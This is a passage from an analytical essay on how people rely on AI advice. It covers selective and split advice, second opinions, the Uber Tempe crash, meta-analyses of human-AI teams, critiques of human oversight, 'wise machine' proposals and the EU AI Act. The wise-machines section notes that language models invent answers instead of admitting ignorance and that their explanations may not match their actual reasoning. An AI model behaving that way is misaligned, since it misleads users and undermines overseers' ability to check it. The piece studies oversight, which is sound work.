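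The errors fit this explanation. If an estimate above 30 per cent counts as predicting a violation, people with selected advice missed 51 per cent of the defendants who violated their terms, while people who always saw advice missed 42 per cent. Among defendants who did not violate their terms, the two groups wrongly flagged 23 and 38 per cent respectively. The score based on plain error also favours low estimates. Someone who believes the risk is 30 per cent can expect a score of 0.58 if she reports 30 per cent and 0.70 if she reports zero. With the squared score, people do best on average by reporting what they believe, and on that score people with selected advice did only 0.011 better than those who always saw it.

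Selective advice may also help people keep making their own judgements. The algorithm never estimated zero risk. People without advice answered zero 10.5 per cent of the time and were more accurate than usual when they did. People who always saw the algorithm's advice almost stopped giving zero as their first answer, but people who received selective advice still did so 11 per cent of the time.

### Letting the system assign the cases

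A bank could go further and let the system decide which files the officer reads. This worked well for Fügener and colleagues' image classifier, which handed a photograph to a person whenever its confidence was below people's average accuracy. But average accuracy doesn't show what a particular person is good at.

Suppose a classifier is right about 75 per cent of faint shadows and 75 per cent of scans from patients with metal implants. A radiologist is right about 90 per cent of the shadows and 60 per cent of the implant scans, so her average is also 75. With 100 scans of each type, she and the classifier would each get 150 right alone. If the system knows her accuracy on each type, it can send her the shadows and keep the implant scans, for a total of 165. It should send her a scan when:

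(her chance of being right − the system's chance) × cost of an error > cost of her time

A radiologist's accuracy is hard to estimate. If she is right 80 per cent of the time on some type of scan, her score on a sample of 20 with known results could easily fall anywhere from 60 to 95 per cent. The hospital would need about 250 scans of each type to get within five points. It would also have to keep measuring, since her accuracy may change with practice and with the mix of scans she receives.

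Noti and Chen avoided part of this problem by pooling many people's estimates. The only information their program used about a user was her estimate in the current case, and they suggest adding her past record or signs of her confidence. But if a system needs her estimate before it can assign a case, she still has to judge the case herself.

Private information is harder to allow for. The system has no record of the flood, so the bakery's file might look like a routine rejection and never reach the officer, who could have found out about the flood. The bank would in effect have automated that decision. It could reduce the risk by letting rejected applicants ask for a human review and by sending the officer a random sample of the files that the system would otherwise settle alone. The sample would also keep him in practice on ordinary cases.

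### Second opinions

A user who doubts an AI system's recommendation may want a second opinion, whose usefulness depends on the second adviser's accuracy. If the AI and the second adviser are each right 75 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are unrelated, they will be right 90 per cent of the time when they agree. When they disagree, the AI will be right only half the time, so the user should examine the question more closely. If the second adviser is only guessing, she learns nothing about the AI's answer from whether the two agree.

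*Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) reports three experiments on second opinions. Participants judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI model that classified 15 of them correctly. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw another online worker's judgement of every review. The researchers selected these workers by how often they had agreed with the AI, which was on about 77, 50 or 30 per cent of the reviews.

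People who saw second opinions followed the AI less often, both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their accuracy did not change significantly. They took longer over each review if the second opinions often contradicted the AI. They were also more confident in their correct answers when the second opinions disagreed with the AI most often. In the second experiment, with 516 people, the effects were similar whether the researchers attributed the second opinions to a person or to another AI. Accuracy fell significantly in two of the four groups that saw second opinions.

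Some of these second opinions were too poor to help. Each review had two possible answers, and the AI got five of the 20 reviews wrong. The workers who disagreed with it most agreed on only 6 reviews, so they could have been right about 11 at most (those 6 and the AI's five errors), or 55 per cent. The participants also may not have tried very hard. The median participant in the first experiment finished in 176 seconds, which is too little time to read 20 reviews of almost 300 words each. People who skim the text have little information beyond the two opinions, so the result may not apply to a doctor who has examined the patient.

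In the third experiment, with 336 participants, people offered second opinions had to click a button to see one. Overall, having this option again reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance, but it no longer took extra time. Compared with similar people who had no such option, those who asked for at least one second opinion over-relied less without rejecting more good advice, but only if the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. People who choose to ask may still be more careful in ways the comparison missed.

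### Advice split by data source

Some AI systems combine several kinds of data, such as photographs and written records, into a single recommendation. Showing a separate recommendation for each kind might help a user notice a conflict or apply what she knows about one of them. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 240 people judged whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable, with advice from GPT-5.1, a model from late 2025. All saw its overall verdict. Some also saw one verdict based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, and half of all participants received written explanations.

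People who saw only the overall verdict decided correctly 61.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.9 per cent for people who saw split verdicts and explanations. The study calls this a rise in appropriate reliance because it counts every correct final decision as appropriate. The next table shows where the rise came from.

| | Overall verdict only | Split verdicts with explanations |
|---|---|---|
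| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

The AI was right about three-quarters of the cars, so following more of its correct advice gained 7.2 points (0.75 × 9.6), and overriding less of its incorrect advice lost 2.1 (0.25 × 8.4). People had simply followed the AI more often. If they had followed it every time, they would have scored 75 per cent. Splitting the verdict accounted for only 2.2 points on average, which could be due to chance.

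Showing separate verdicts for the photographs and the specifications made people more likely to follow the advice when the two verdicts agreed. They followed right advice 80 per cent of the time instead of 70.8, but overrode wrong advice only 25 per cent of the time instead of 37.5. When the verdicts conflicted, seeing the conflict made almost no difference.

The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether its two verdicts agreed or not. The experiment therefore shows that people treat agreement as confirmation without knowing whether it is. This habit could help users of a system whose verdicts conflict mostly when it is wrong. But both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes, so agreement between them is less reassuring than agreement between two independent appraisers. The researchers suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they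 conflict, and telling users what a conflict implies about the system's reliability.

### Prompts in conversational systems

A chatbot can ask the user questions during the conversation. Tankelevitch and colleagues propose building in support for planning and self-evaluation. Before answering a loan officer's request about the bakery, for example, a chatbot could ask what he has to decide and which facts he already has. This might remind him to mention the flood. After answering, it could ask him to explain the conclusion in his own words and say how sure he is. If he can't explain why the bakery is a bad risk, he has a reason to go back to the file.

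Tankelevitch and colleagues did not test these prompts in an experiment, and they recognise that the prompts would add to the user's mental load. Results from related designs are mixed. Maier and colleagues' notes on how people had used a chatbot reduced requests for full answers but did not make people better at judging their own answers. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* describes a more promising experiment, in which people gave their opinion on each aspect of a decision and then discussed their differences with the system. These participants relied on the system more appropriately than people who saw conventional explanations.

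A chatbot could also ask the user to look for a counterargument, or supply one itself. As with explanations, this helps only if the counterargument tends to be more convincing when the first answer is wrong. Suppose a chatbot is right about 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and the user switches to the other answer whenever the counterargument convinces her. If 30 per cent of counterarguments convince her whether or not the first answer was right, she abandons 24 right answers, corrects 6 wrong ones and ends with 62 right. If she is convinced by 10 per cent of the counterarguments to right answers and 60 per cent of those to wrong ones, she ends with 84. She is more likely to tell right answers from wrong ones if she looks for evidence the chatbot didn't have, such as the tax return, than if she judges how persuasive the counterargument sounds.

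### Better discrimination or a different rate of following

A design improves discrimination if it widens the gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice. The figures for right advice in the first two rows are estimates from the published averages.

| Design | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing steps, choosing the ingredient to remove | 72% → 67% | 64% → 48% | 8 → 19 points |
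| Forcing steps, choosing its replacement as well | 46% → 41% | 30% → 26% | 16 → 15 points |
| Split verdicts with explanations | 68% → 77% | 56% → 65% | 12 → 13 points |
| Second opinions on every case | fell | fell | no gain in accuracy |

Forcing steps have the strongest evidence of improving discrimination, but only for the first half of the task, possibly because people could see the bread or rice in the photograph once they stopped to look. Choosing the best replacement meant weighing flavour against carbohydrate for about ten ingredients, and more time may not have helped people who didn't know the answer. Similarly, making a loan officer pause could help him notice a misread tax return, but not learn about a flood that isn't in the file.

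Split verdicts made people follow the AI more, and second opinions made them follow it less. A bank could use either to change how often its officers follow the system, but it would first need to know whether they should follow it more or less. According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the designs that have helped people elsewhere tell correct advice from incorrect advice gave them information about reliability, such as how likely the advice was to be right in the case at hand.

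Selective advice and assigned cases can improve the final decisions without making the user any better at telling good advice from bad, because a program makes that distinction. That is enough while the program's estimates are accurate, but with a new type of borrower it may withhold good advice or send the loan officer the wrong files.

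## Whether systems should depend on the user's judgement

If a bank's software can choose which advice to show and which files to assign, the bank may wonder why it should depend on the loan officer's judgement at all. It could let the software decide every application, or keep the officer only for the kinds of file where he has proved useful.

### Reasons to depend on the user

People can catch failures that nobody planned for. Before Allegheny County noticed that its database had been returning false zeros, its hotline staff had investigated many of the families whose risk scores were too low.

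The value of this safeguard depends on how much accuracy it loses when nothing is wrong. Suppose the system is normally right about 90 per cent of applications, and the officer's overrides lower that to 88. When bad data cut the system's accuracy to 60 per cent, his overrides raise it to 80. The bank then gains from his overrides only if the data are bad more than one week in eleven. If they lower accuracy by just 0.2 points in a normal week, one bad week in a hundred is enough. Relying on a user who often overrides good recommendations can therefore reduce overall accuracy when failures are rare.

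Users also supply facts and values that the system lacks. The officer knows about the flood, and he can see that a later repayment date would help. But once the bank knows that closures matter, it can add a question about them to the application form. It can also decide in advance how much an applicant's loss should count, which would be fairer than letting each officer choose his own weight. The officer is hardest to replace when the decision depends on a fact that nobody thought to ask for.

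Finally, a person can answer for the decision. The bakery's owner can ask the officer for his reasons and complain if they are bad. Karlan and Allen mention a related legal idea, the "right to an explanation" in the EU's data protection regulation of 2016. But an officer who can't interpret the score and has no time to check it can tell her little beyond the score itself. The managers who bought the system could answer for it at least as well. Somebody must be responsible, but this is a reason to choose the officer only if he has real control over the outcome.

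### Duties for the firms that build the system

Karlan and Allen want the people who design, program and sell a system to exercise practical wisdom too, so that not everything is left to the user. They call this "practical wisdom by design". The table applies their proposals to the company that supplies the bank's software.

| Stage | What the firm should do | Example for the bank's supplier |
|---|---|---|
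| Design | Foresee unusual cases, and how people behave after hours without an error | Find out which businesses the loan records misrepresent, such as those that closed for part of a year |
| Implementation | Test the software in situations that users will meet | Enter tax returns that cover only nine months |
| Marketing | Tell buyers where the system fails and what the alternatives are | Publish error rates by type of business, next to those of a simple scorecard |

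At the implementation stage, they want programmers to actively help make the system wise instead of just carrying out other people's plans. They contrast this with Kearns and Roth's *The Ethical Algorithm* (2019), which, as they read it, leaves ethical choices to people who make them before coding starts. Programmers are well placed to see, for example, that removing race from the inputs may achieve little if postcodes can stand in for it. The supplier would have to compare the system's results across groups to find out whether this is happening.

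Karlan and Allen criticize firms such as DeepMind and OpenAI for advertising "safe" AI, because safety also depends on how people use a system. Buyers who believe the advertisement may stop looking for errors. Firms also have little reason to mention that a simple statistical model would sometimes do as well as a large network, since they can't charge much for a simple model. Karlan and Allen accept that honest marketing may cost a company money, and conclude that regulators should require disclosure.

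The concept of wisdom helps to show that the stages depend on each other, although a safety engineer could have drawn up most of this list without it. For example, it is almost impossible for loan officers to decide wisely when a supplier hides its error rate for flooded businesses. Publishing the figure would spare every officer the work of discovering it.

### What happened in Tempe

Karlan and Allen blame the Tempe crash partly on a lack of wisdom at the design stage. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). At about ten in the evening, a woman was pushing a bicycle across a lit road, away from any crosswalk. Uber's test car, a modified Volvo, was approaching at about 45 miles an hour.

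| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and labels her a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Changes the label repeatedly between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
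| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. The NTSB thought that drugs had possibly impaired her judgement of the traffic.

Uber's engineers had not programmed the software to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Each time the software changed the woman's label, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not detect that she was moving across the road. The engineers had added the one-second delay to prevent violent braking at false alarms, and the software gave the operator no warning during that second. If the software could not prevent a collision by braking within its limits, it would not brake hard just to lessen the impact.

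Karlan and Allen write that the combination of person and machine was unsafe even if the algorithm "was designed to be as safe as it could be". The NTSB's findings show that it was not. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators routinely met pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. After the crash, Uber changed the software to allow for such pedestrians and to keep an object's history when its label changed.

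The company had removed other protections. It switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever its software was driving, because the two radar systems could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew from two people to one. Fortune (2019) reports that other companies, such as General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. Uber banned phones and filmed its operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings. When they did, between April 2017 and February 2018, they caught 18 operators breaking the rule. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. Uber had rewarded her for good performance a few months earlier.

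### A wiser operator or a different system

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor. It concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

By a rough calculation, the operator could have stopped in time if she had noticed the woman three seconds before the impact. At 45 miles an hour the car covered 66 feet a second, or 198 feet in three seconds. If she took 1.5 seconds to react, the car would have travelled 99 feet before braking and about 74 feet more while braking at 0.92 g, the average rate the police estimated it could achieve. In a test a few nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in similar dark clothes from 637 feet away, though the officer was driving at 5 miles an hour and knew that someone would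 be there.

It is less clear that practical wisdom would have kept the operator's eyes on the road. The NTSB ruled out lack of knowledge as a factor. She had completed a three-week course that included practice with dummies standing in for jaywalkers, and had since driven this route 73 times with the software in control. Karlan and Allen could reply that a wise operator knows her attention will drift and leaves her phone in her bag. That would have helped, but the NTSB describes prolonged distraction as a typical effect of supervising a machine that usually works, so a company can't plan on hiring only people who resist it.

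Changes to the car would have worked wherever the operator was looking. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that its standard emergency braking would have prevented the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. In Uber's simulation, its revised software braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Each company was testing its own product on a crash it already knew about, and Volvo assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British organisation, recreated the situation on a closed course, and the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

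A different system was therefore the more dependable way to prevent this crash. There was still reason to keep the operator, because an experimental car will also fail in ways its engineers haven't foreseen. If an operator misses a third of hazards, automatic braking misses 15 per cent, and their failures are unrelated, the two together will miss 5 per cent. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's emergency braking on, brought back the second operator and began to monitor operators' attention as they drove.

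The Tempe crash is stronger evidence against depending on a person's vigilance than against depending on their judgement. The operator had to wait for a rare event and act within seconds, whereas the loan officer has the whole file and more time to decide. The loan officer's job becomes more like the operator's if he approves recommendations all day and only one in fifty is wrong.

### When people and AI do worse together

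Experiments in which people have time to judge also give reason for doubt. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of more than 100 such experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, that is a loss of about 2 points. Combinations did worse at making decisions than at creating content. They outperformed the better of the two alone when people were better than the AI, but fell short of it when the AI was better.

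Most of the systems in that analysis were not generative. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) covered generative AI with an almost entirely new set of studies and found much the same pattern.

| Comparison, in standard deviations | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

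A bank deciding whether to keep the officer needs the second row, but few experimenters collect the data for it. Only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis included the AI working alone. That analysis used AI agents to find the studies and extract the figures, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each step, so the data may contain some mistakes.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the combination, because researchers choose the better of the person and the AI after seeing the scores, so luck tends to inflate its score. If the two were equally good and each average came from 50 scores, luck would raise the higher average by about 0.08 standard deviations, which is too little to explain a gap of 0.35.

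A more serious limitation is that results differed greatly between experiments, and Vaccaro and colleagues attribute almost all of this variation to real differences between the experiments. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular bank. People and AI together did better when they handled separate parts of a task. Experiments with explanations showed larger gains over people alone, but that could be only because explanations make people more likely to follow an AI that is better than they are. These are associations across studies, so they don't show what caused the differences.

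An experiment can also leave out knowledge that a user would contribute at work. In Fügener's experiment with photographs and Schemmer's with hotel reviews, participants had no facts that the system lacked. The loan officer does have such facts, and so did the bail judges, but most of the judges still did worse than their algorithm.

### Oversight that people cannot provide

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green uses such evidence to criticise rules that require governments to have a person oversee an algorithm. These rules assume that the person will protect the public from the algorithm's errors, biases and inflexibility. Green argues that the great majority of research shows people can't do this reliably, so the rules create a false sense of security. An agency may adopt a dangerous tool because someone will be checking it, and the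 vendor and policymakers then face less pressure to answer for the harm it does.

The crash of Uber's self-driving car shows how responsibility can shift in this way. Uber's engineers had limited the software's braking in certain emergencies and relied on the operator to respond to them. Investigators correctly named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash, although better software would probably have prevented it.

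The hotline staff in Allegheny County are a partial counterexample. They made up for many scores that were too low but had less success with scores that were too high. Their record supports keeping people who can sometimes catch errors, but not relying on them to catch every one.

Defenders of relying on the user's judgement can reply that averages over untrained people don't show what trained people could do. Vaccaro and colleagues found that online crowdworkers gained less from AI than other participants did, which suggests that studies of crowdworkers underestimate what professionals can achieve. But these gains were measured against people working alone, so they don't show that professionals with AI do better than the AI alone. Training may not be enough either, since ChatGPT's errors still misled the doctors in Pakistan who had been trained in AI.

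Some users do better than others, so a bank could let only its best officers override the system. Suppose ten officers each handle 1,000 applications, and the system alone would get 900 of each officer's 1,000 right. With overrides, nine officers get 880 right and the tenth gets 920 right.

| Who may override | Right decisions out of 10,000 |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 8,840 |
| Nobody | 9,000 |
| Only the best officer | 9,020 |

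Most of the improvement comes from stopping the other nine officers from overriding the system. The best officer adds only 20 right decisions, though he may still be worth keeping for the rare week when the data are bad. The bank could also use his overrides to find out what the system is missing and correct the system for everyone.

Neither side can settle by argument whether a given group of users is good enough. If Green is right about the usual result, a bank or government agency should have to show that its own users improve on the system before it counts them as a safeguard.

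### Building metacognition into the machine

If users are poor at monitoring an algorithm, perhaps it could monitor itself. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Imagining and building wise machines* that AI needs wisdom for problems that no calculation can solve, such as those with conflicting values or unknown probabilities. In their account, a wise person has many strategies for such problems, including rules of thumb, stories and formal analysis. She also needs metacognition to get the information a strategy requires, choose between strategies that conflict, and check that the result makes sense.

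Johnson and colleagues give the example of a cardiologist who realises she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She asks a junior colleague who knows the patient's history, considers whether his experience applies to this case, and then accepts his view. According to Johnson and colleagues, current language models do parts of this badly. The models often invent an answer instead of admitting ignorance, and have trouble judging their own abilities and the strength of their evidence.

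One proposed remedy is a checkpoint where the system pauses if its confidence is too low, then tries again or looks for outside verification. Another is a separate program that looks for contradictions in the system's output. Training is difficult because developers usually reward a model for its output, so it may learn to imitate a wise person's decisions without reasoning wisely. Johnson and colleagues suggest rewarding it only when both the answer and the strategy behind it are right. But they also cite evidence that models' explanations may not match their actual reasoning, which would make the strategy hard to check. The paper is a proposal and does not test a wise machine.

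Such a system could spare the loan officer some work. It might flag the sudden fall in the bakery's income and prompt him to check whether the shop had closed for part of the year. He would then only have to find the answer, without needing to know beforehand that the question mattered.

The user would still need to know how far to trust the system's advice on applications it doesn't flag. Suppose the system is wrong about 100 of 1,000 applications, and flags 80 of those along with 45 that it got right. Of the 875 it doesn't flag, it is wrong about 20.

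| | Applications | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 125 | 80 | 64% |
| Not flagged | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |

The officer can now concentrate on 125 files instead of 1,000. But the remaining 20 errors are in files the machine did not flag, and he would have to read about 44 of those to find each error. He will probably do better to accept the recommendations on the unflagged files and let the bank audit a random sample. With a new kind of borrower, the flags and the recommendations could fail together, and the audit would be the bank's main chance of finding out.

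Self-monitoring also doesn't resolve the conflict of values. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a wise machine might default to inaction when an action could harm someone. In lending, inaction means refusing the loan. That protects the bank but may harm the bakery's owner, so someone still has to decide whose loss matters more.

They expect AI to remain a tool that supports human wisdom in the medium term, though they also write that AI systems increasingly act as agents. They leave open whether relying on a machine for metacognition would make people less wise or help them as glasses help someone with poor sight. If a machine shows an officer the right question for every file, he may stop thinking of questions himself. That may be acceptable for questions the machine shows reliably, but he would be less likely to think of one it leaves out.

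### What European law asks of users

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes some of these demands legal duties. It distinguishes providers, who develop a system, from deployers, such as the bank, who use it. Its strictest rules apply to systems it classes as high-risk, including those that assess individuals' creditworthiness. The bakery's owner would therefore be covered if she borrowed in her own name.

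| Article, as adopted in 2024 | Who must act | What they must do |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers | Take measures to ensure, as far as they can, that staff who work with AI have enough AI literacy for their role |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
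| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Give the task of oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

Article 4 has applied since February 2025. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing it with a much weaker duty on itself and the member states to encourage AI literacy. The amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027, or August 2028 for systems that form part of regulated products. A bank should therefore check the amended text before relying on the 2024 wording.

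Article 14 partly answers Green's criticism by giving the provider some of the responsibility for making oversight possible. But awareness of automation bias is a weak requirement, since it may only make an officer override more often. Article 26 is more demanding, since it mentions authority and support as well as training. An officer lacks support if his manager won't allow him twenty minutes to call an insurer, however well trained he is.

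The three articles don't specify a test of competence. A bank could offer training certificates as evidence, but the operator in Tempe had completed a course that required trainees to pass written and driving tests. Records of people's work, such as the officer's results on fictional applications mixed into his files, would be better evidence. The bank would need far more than 20 of these applications, because luck would strongly affect his score on only 20.

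Even an accurate result would apply only to the system he is using. Suppose he reliably catches 60 per cent of bad recommendations and overturns 5 per cent of good ones. If the system is wrong about 100 applications in 1,000, he corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 45, so the bank gains from his oversight. If an update reduces the system's errors to 20 in 1,000, he corrects 12 and introduces 49. He is as skilled as before, but the bank would now make fewer mistakes if he followed every recommendation.
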